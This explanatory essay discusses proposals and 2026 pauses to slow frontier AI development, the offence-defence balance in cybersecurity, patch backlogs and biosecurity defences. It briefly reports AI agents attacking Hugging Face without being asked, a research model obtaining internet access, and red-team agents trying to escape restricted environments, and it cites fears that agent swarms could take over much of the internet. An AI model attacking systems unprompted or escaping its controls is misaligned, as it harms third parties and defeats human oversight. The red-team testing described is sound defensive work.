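A single company can seldom delay the spread of a capability by much. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, the public would have had a model of that kind about three weeks earlier than it did. The restriction may have delayed copies without safeguards for longer, because other developers couldn't openly collect the model's answers to train their own. Anthropic says its current protections against distillation cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. Nobody has shown how many weeks this reduction adds to the capability lag.

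A delay of a few months is useful in software because defenders can sometimes find and fix a flaw in that time. It would probably help less in biology, where identifying a dangerous virus with a model doesn't also produce a vaccine, and testing and manufacturing a vaccine usually take much longer than writing a patch.

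## Slowing the development of the most capable models

Access restrictions limit who can use a finished model. A developer can also delay training its next model, so everyone gets it later and rivals have less to react to.

Releasing a model can speed up rivals. It shows that a method works, so other companies stop spending money on alternatives. Customers start asking every supplier for the same thing, and investors fund it. Competitors can also study the product and train their own models on its answers. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later. Google already had a suitable language model, so ChatGPT probably affected its willingness to release a chatbot more than its ability to build one.

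In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that being ahead in AI "accelerates the field". He thinks a leading company can also pull its rivals towards better safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards more powerful AI, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that setting an example from second place would work, though less well.

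Competition also makes short delays difficult. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. He postponed the release for almost a week of tests, which showed that the model was less capable than they had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that he called the decision "painful" because of market pressure.

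### What forecasters expected before GPT-4

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how different launch plans would affect racing among AI developers. The plans varied in timing, publicity and how OpenAI would sell access.

The forecasters expected less racing if OpenAI waited another six months to release GPT-4, or if it publicised the model more quietly than it had GPT-3. OpenAI doubted that quiet publicity would achieve much, because it had learned from recent launches that people notice a new ability anyway when it is easy to try.

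OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without waiting the extra six months. It did not explain this choice in the system card, or say how much the forecasters thought the delay would help. It may have judged that it had already waited long enough, since it had finished training the model in August 2022.

A separate OpenAI study of international effects concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed conditions that could speed up racing, including government innovation policies and the know-how scientists share with one another. OpenAI described its forecasting methods as experimental. Nobody can check the main forecast, because GPT-4 had only one launch.

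### Proposals to pace the frontier

Companies may be unwilling to slow down alone even if they would all prefer to slow down together. Suppose two companies would both be safer at half speed. Each would gain customers by continuing if the other slowed, and lose customers by slowing if the other continued, so both continue. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies it to AI companies.

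On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that describes the same problem. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

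The signatories of the open letter from frontier lab employees feared that AI would speed up AI research until people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing all frontier AI development, in case the world ever needs them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to stop. OpenAI endorsed work on these tools in a company statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

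In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers responsible for three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together on pacing development without waiting for such tools.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued the same month that the slowdown should start now, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and he worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

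His plan has three steps, each with its own conditions:

| Step | What would happen | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get access like an employee's and check whether a company keeps its safety promises | Nothing for Anthropic, which committed to it alone; he wants governments to require it of the others |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Government support, because some agreements between rivals raise legal problems |
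| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Some way of verifying that the other side complies |

Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore wants restrictions on chip sales to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

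He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two, mostly for AI companies to make their models safer, could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a reason closer to the worry that AI is advancing faster than society can adapt when he said that society might need time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

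On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt. The law would also block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He did not specify the thresholds, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes.

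The waiting period would matter most if companies produced such models quickly. If a company trained one every four months, each model would be the newest for four months, and a 90-day wait would keep it out of this research for about three of them. Researchers could still use the previous model, so research would slow by much less than three-quarters.

OpenAI made its own proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safeguards improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. But Pachocki admitted that companies can't easily compare their perplexity scores.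 The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new safety policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The exception follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, but it may cover most situations, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

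Both OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some training later in the year:

| Company | What it stopped | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks in the summer | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model got limited internet access |
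| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Precaution |

OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the problems in its own systems before it resumed training. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position but has not published an estimate of how much.

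Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company is using the time to protect its model weights and make its models' behaviour more reliable. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

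Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and began a trial in which newly trained models that advance the frontier must wait 14 days before helping develop more capable ones. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, smaller research projects continue, and Amodei says the company will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January. He calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

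In early December 2026, OpenAI was training again while Anthropic waited. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposal. The companies had not slowed down together, and the limits Amodei and OpenAI wanted were still proposals.

### What a slower leader does to the spread

The pauses gave OpenAI and Anthropic time to repair their own security. Whether a pause also gives society time depends on how other developers make progress. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its followers and works at half speed for the next six months. It makes three months' worth of progress while they make six:

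remaining lead = 6 + 3 − 6 = 3 months

Now take a dangerous ability that the leader would have reached three months from now at full speed. The slowdown affects its spread as follows, counting from today:

| Case | Leader has the ability | Followers have it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months |
| Slowdown, independent followers | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months |
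| Slowdown, followers who copy | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |

If the followers work independently, they reach the ability in month 9 whatever the leader does. If they then publish their weights, novices get it on the same date as they would have without the slowdown. The slowdown may even hurt defenders, who would first see the ability in a real model only three months before it spread, instead of six. Good forecasts could make up for some of the lost warning.

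If the followers progress by copying the leader, everyone gets the ability three months later. An agreement for all developers to slow down equally would have the same effect. The hospitals that needed 26 months to rebuild their defences would then have three more months. Neither slowdown delays the spread of abilities that the leader's current models already have, because followers can copy or match those while the leader waits.

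When several companies lead, followers can copy another leader if one slows down. Anthropic's delay would postpone the spread of a new ability by at most about six weeks, and only if no other company reached that ability first.

The leading companies seem to develop new abilities largely without copying each other's finished models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, too soon for OpenAI to have built it in response. A pause by one company would therefore probably not slow the others much, unless the others also felt less pressure to hurry.

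The developers of open-weight models probably copy frontier models to some extent, but nobody outside those companies knows how much. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", while several Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. According to Epoch AI's measurements, open models stayed three or four months behind on average even though the frontier had sped up since 2024, so open models must have sped up too. Copying would produce this pattern, but so would better chips and published research, which help all developers.

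A long pause by all the leading companies would be a better test, because followers that relied on copying would slow down some months later. The pauses of 2026 were too short and involved too few companies to show this effect.

A company can also hinder copiers without pausing training. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities out of public products, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Copiers then couldn't get a new model's answers, but the company could still use the model to help build a successor.

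### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In late September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If AI will decide which country has the strongest economy and armed forces, the country that finishes second may never recover. On this view, a country that slows down alone faces a nearly certain loss, while the dangers of moving fast are uncertain.

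This objection is serious because the American lead is small. Amodei puts it at six to 12 months in most cases. A year at half speed would set American developers back six months, which could erase the whole lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed. The United States would then have less influence over safety standards, and Chinese companies might publish the weights of the most capable models in the world. If they did, novices would get better tools at the same time as defenders.

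Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead by restricting chips and preventing theft and distillation. Thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that China would struggle to advance the frontier by itself. If they are right about how much Chinese developers depend on American models and chips, an American slowdown would slow China too. But the same restrictions make an agreement harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

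Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). There is a good argument for leaving the decision to each company. A company knows its own model best and can delay it for as long as necessary, whereas a general slowdown also holds back companies that have solved their safety problems.

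The weakness of this approach is that a delay hurts the company, while other people bear much of the risk. Anthropic found even a week's delay painful, and a less careful company might have skipped the tests. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* that Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate.

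A slowdown could also cost lives. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and a slowdown delayed this by three months, the cost would be:

10,000,000 × ½ × ¼ = 1,250,000 deaths

That is more than most terrorist attacks could plausibly cause, and it covers only one group of diseases. But the calculation assumes that a three-month delay in AI delays the cures by three months. Testing a drug on patients takes years, and researchers could keep using existing models in the meantime, so the real delay might be much shorter. If a slowdown prevented a disaster that would have made governments shut down AI research, the cures might even arrive sooner. Nobody can estimate these effects well,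 but a slowdown that does nothing for safety would clearly not be worth delaying cures.

Other critics object to the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning the race. A rule that slows everyone would help it keep its lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that regulators would hold too much power and that large companies would write the rules to keep out competitors. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so it would not affect small companies until they tried to catch up.

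Some people think the proposals are much too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause if every relevant country joined it, since fear of China would then no longer be a reason to refuse.

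### Checking that others have slowed down

Much of the disagreement depends on whether companies and countries could verify that others had slowed down. A government that can see its rival slowing down loses less by slowing too. Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on this principle, and each side let the other's inspectors visit its bases to check compliance.

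Parts of AI development are visible enough for a similar system. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town and are visible in satellite images. The chip records and location checks that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed could help inspectors count the chips inside. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell what the chips are doing. A company could present a training run as ordinary customer use, or make faster progress with the same chips by improving its algorithms.

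Evaluators embedded in the companies could check these things, which is why Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI promised in September to admit them too, and Anthropic has started working with some. However, Thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Chinese and American companies would have far more reason to refuse inspectors from each other's countries.

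The United States and China have begun with an easier step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September. Either country could use it to warn the other about an escaped AI agent, but not to find out how fast the other is training its next model.

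## Strengthening defences before capabilities spread

Many defences, such as backing up hospital records, don't require knowing how fast anyone is training the next AI model. They also don't require an agreement between rivals or inspectors to check it. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures adaptation, meaning steps that reduce the harm expected from an AI capability however far it has already spread. They call society's capacity to keep taking such steps resilience.

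*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing and cars weren't getting slower. Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, while speed limits and drink-driving laws made them rarer. But cars had been common for decades by then, and society may not have that long to adapt to AI.

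### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to harm into five stages. Somebody develops the capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions and slowdowns act on the first two stages. Society can adapt at the other three by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against it, or remedying its effects.

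Suppose a beginner with a harness like ARTEX breaks into a hospital through an old server that lets staff log in from home, then locks the patient records and demands a ransom.

Governments could deter attacks by helping each other trace and prosecute hackers. Prosecution deters only people who expect to be caught, though, and attackers in a country that protects its hackers may not expect that. A hospital could also take an old server off the public internet, so that a beginner's hacking tool never finds it.

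To defend itself, the hospital could patch the server, require a second login check, and keep patient records on a separate network. It could also exchange warnings with other hospitals, since the same tool will probably target them too.

A remedy limits the harm after a beginner's attack has succeeded. The hospital can restore its records from offline backups, switch to the paper procedures its staff have practised, and divert ambulances to a neighbouring hospital. Backup generators help if the attack also cuts the electricity, and a compensation scheme can spread the cost. Far fewer patients will be harmed if the hospital recovers in two days rather than six weeks.

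The three kinds of measure multiply. If a hospital faces 10 attempts a year, each has a 20% chance of success, and each success causes 30 days of disruption, then:

10 × 20% × 30 = 60 days of disruption a year

If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve one of these numbers:

5 × 10% × 15 = 7.5 days of disruption a year

Together, the three measures removed seven-eighths of the harm without any of them having to be very effective. But a free tool that made attempts eight times as common would bring the total back to 60 days.

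### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. An AI model that finds software flaws can help either, and much depends on who gets it first. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) argues that the balance currently favours attackers and may continue to for some time. Once both sides have similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and attackers can use a flaw before defenders have finished patching it. Rescorla doesn't count Mozilla's success in fixing Firefox as evidence against his view, because Mozilla had early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

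The balance also depends on how fast defenders can install fixes, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Software projects usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy now protects users less, since AI agents can build a working exploit from small public clues.

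Healthcare organisations typically allow themselves 30 days to install a patch. *Healthcare's 30-day patch policy may already be obsolete* (Weiss, 2026) compares this with a median of five days in 2025 between a serious flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Most published flaws never reach that list, so the comparison makes the danger look more general than it is. For flaws that do reach it, a hospital that uses its full 30 days is typically exposed for more than three weeks.

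Attackers have another advantage, which is that they need only one gap. If a hospital has 100 machines that an attacker can reach, and each has a 1% chance of missing an important patch, the chance of at least one gap is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The same arithmetic can favour defenders once an intruder is inside. If the intruder needs five more steps to reach the patient records, and each carries a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of getting through unnoticed is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The hospital needs to notice only one of the five steps, provided someone responds to the alarm.

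### Flaws found and flaws fixed in 2026

AI has made finding flaws much cheaper, but fixing them still takes people. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) counts the flaws that its models have found in open-source software since November 2025. It stood as follows on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws of all severities |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
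| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. The share of real flaws patched is probably higher, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those may describe flaws that don't exist. By May, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but comparing them gives no evidence that patching is catching up with discovery.

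The maintainers spend much of their time checking reports. OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a published flaw. The rest needed about as much expert attention, since proving that nobody can exploit a bug is often harder than confirming that somebody can.

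Someone else can check AI bug reports before they reach maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Large companies can also do more of the work themselves. Microsoft's September update fixed about 964 flaws, according to a count by the security firm Tenable cited in FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026), though AI didn't necessarily find them all.

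AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study in which about half of the AI-written patches failed. A bad patch can be worse than none if people wrongly believe it protects them.

Rescorla suggests rewriting old programs instead of repairing them one flaw at a time. Many serious flaws come from languages such as C, which let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Rewriting used to cost too much, but developers recently used an Anthropic model to move Bun, a widely used programming tool, into Rust in less than two weeks. However, Bun wasn't written in C, and Rescorla warns that people can't easily review so much new AI-written code. It is still unclear whether large rewrites make software safer.

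### Old flaws and slow organisations

Many attackers can use old flaws. The security group Cisco Talos studied the flaws that attackers targeted most in 2025 and found that 32% were over a decade old (Help Net Security, *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*). Cisco Talos' *Inside the Talos 2025 Year in Review* reports that 40% of the top 100 worked because organisations were running devices that were no longer supported.

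Verizon's annual study of data breaches suggests that patching is getting slower. CyberScoop reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, so AI didn't cause the delay. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that attackers exploited software flaws in 31% of the incidents Verizon analysed and used stolen passwords in 13%.

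Old software flaws help unskilled attackers most because other people have already done the difficult work. A flaw that has been public for ten years usually has ready-made attack programs and published explanations, which AI models may have learned from. Suppose a small hospital's software has 20 old flaws and five that nobody has discovered. If the hospital installs every available patch, a beginner who depends on known flaws has no way in, but an expert may still find one of the other five. This protection will weaken as AI models get better at finding new flaws for beginners.

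The organisations with the most to lose are often the slowest to patch. SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity* cites a finding by the ratings company Moody's that healthcare, education and public finance, which depend heavily on complicated old systems, often lag behind technology and telecommunications firms. In the Talos discussion, a Cisco representative says customers usually want to patch, but their network equipment has been stable for years and taking it offline can disrupt the business. In a hospital, that can mean postponing scans or operations.

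A technology firm may have engineers who test updates automatically and install them overnight, while a school may have one technician who also has other duties. Small public agencies have a similar problem. Rescorla thinks governments could help a lot by identifying the most important systems, issuing guidance and paying for some of the work.

Even an organisation with enough staff may not know which flaws it has. About a quarter of the 100 most-targeted flaws were in shared components buried inside other software, according to Cisco Talos' *2025 Talos Year in Review*. Fixing such a component once is cheap compared with installing the fix in every product that contains it. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, describes a model by IBM and Red Hat of a hypothetical flaw in a component that could affect 285,000 business applications:

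| | Repairing the shared code | Installing the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About two weeks for a serious flaw | Almost 55 days on average for serious flaws in applications |
| Work | A few maintainers | 5.7 million hours across all the applications |
| Cost | No figure per flaw | $712.5 million across all the applications |

The two-week figure is Anthropic's average for flaws found by Mythos Preview, and the 55-day figure comes from separate research that IBM and Red Hat cite. The modelled cost works out at 20 hours and $2,500 per application. IBM and Red Hat sell software support, so they have a reason to make the problem look expensive, but even a tenth of their total would be $71 million for a single flaw. By comparison, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Project Glasswing.

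Organisations also install fixes slowly compared with how fast AI capabilities spread. IBM and Red Hat cite another study in which half of the flaws in outside components were still unfixed after 358 days. If organisations fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month, about 70% would remain after six months. Six months is within the range of recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models at hacking. More money for finding flaws will therefore help less than it could unless hospitals and schools also get money to install the fixes.

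### Defences against biological attacks

Rescorla thinks defences against AI-assisted biological weapons will largely have to be physical, because nobody can make an open-weight model refuse dangerous requests. For example, companies that make DNA screen orders by comparing each one with the genes of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. This can stop a novice even when an AI model has given them good advice.

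Many of the largest suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Legal requirements have developed more slowly. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it didn't cover private buyers, and in May 2025 the president ordered its revision. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

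A customer can avoid screening by finding a supplier that doesn't screen, or by making DNA on a machine in their own laboratory. Screening can also miss dangerous sequences. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers as a test, and 36 sent them. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that some screening software missed toxins redesigned with AI. An update caught most of them, but developers will have to keep updating the software.

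Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak once people are infected. Doctors report unusual illnesses, laboratories test samples, and some cities test sewage for viruses. International rules require governments to tell the World Health Organization about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but they have to detect the outbreak first. Most tests detect particular known germs. Laboratories can find unfamiliar ones by reading all the genetic material in a sample, but this costs more and few places do it routinely.

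Early detection is valuable because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak nine days earlier means finding it at 100 cases instead of 800. Health workers can trace the contacts of 100 people much more easily.

Protective equipment works even when nobody has identified the germ. A well-fitted respirator filters particles from the air whether they carry influenza or something new. Employers in many countries must provide respirators for workers who face known hazards, but such rules don't guarantee a supply for shop workers and bus drivers in a pandemic. The United States gave out much of its national stockpile of respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived.

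Broad countermeasures would work against many germs at once. Ventilation and air filters already do this to some extent, though building rules seldom require enough of either to stop an epidemic. Some antiviral drugs work against several related viruses, but vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses are mostly still in research. Generally, no law requires anyone to develop a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut that to 100 days.

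### The case for resilience over restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan defended resilience in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI was dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling a product. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it comes before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal law-making.

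They don't oppose every restriction. They call US export controls on chips modest, and they think testing models before release could give defenders more time. But open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, so a government that wanted to hold a capability back for longer would need much stronger powers. It might have to license new models, ban some open ones, and perhaps limit where researchers can travel.

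Their main historical warning is the US government's attempt to restrict encryption, which it feared criminals would use to hide their messages. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door for official access, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

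Encryption is an imperfect comparison for AI because it mainly protects its users, while a model that builds exploits can also be used to attack them. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that, by contrast, Americans accepted a larger surveillance apparatus after terrorists began using dynamite.

Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, are a closer comparison. They did billions of dollars of damage, but governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers. Companies made browsers and operating systems safer, tested software automatically, patched it faster, and paid people to report flaws. Some of the automatic testing tools, which anyone could download, found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders got more out of these tools than attackers did because they had deeper access to their own systems.

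Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful. Fifteen-year-olds took leading shopping sites offline, and government action might have reduced the harm. They also recommend paying people to report software flaws, which has become harder since AI made reports easy to write. The makers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports because too many were poorly researched or invented. Google suspended payments for reports of open-source flaws on 1 October 2026, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

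### When one success is too many

Companies learned to stop computer worms by suffering many of them. Learning this way works only if society recovers from each attack well enough to prepare for the next. If defences stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. For hacking attempts on hospitals, stopping all but one in 100 would be an excellent record, but a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.

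A restriction that halved the attempts would lower the chance to about 39%, a worthwhile reduction that still leaves a serious risk. Better screening would lower it further, while respirators and early detection could keep a successful attack from becoming a pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that society can intervene at many stages of a biological attack, but several of the defences they rely on are voluntary, incomplete or unfinished. Until those defences work, their argument is a better case for building them faster than for doing without restrictions.

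Their argument is stronger for hacking. Most victims can recover, each repaired flaw makes the next attack harder, and restricting AI models doesn't fix the flaws in a ten-year-old server. An attack that shut down a power grid for weeks would be an exception, and a temporary restriction could be worth its drawbacks in that case too.

### When governments don't act

Resilience also requires governments to pass laws, find money, coordinate agencies and get warnings to thousands of hospitals and schools. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming, and write that its capacity "has been hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points". Even on auditing and transparency, where they and their opponents largely agree, they had yet to see concrete federal action.

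This is a serious problem for their position, because restricting a model takes far fewer people than building resilience. One government letter took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, while patching hospital systems takes work at every hospital. A government that can't organise resilience might still manage to delay a dangerous model for a few months. It probably couldn't run a permanent system of licences and inspections, which would take the same competence as resilience.

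Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a country relying only on restrictions will suffer more if a breakthrough suddenly makes dangerous models cheap to train. A country that rejects restrictions but doesn't fund resilience is no better prepared, and may face the danger sooner.

Some advocates of resilience count it as an advantage that it imposes no costs on AI companies. But without public money, hospitals, schools and small agencies that already can't keep up with their software patches will have to pay for it.
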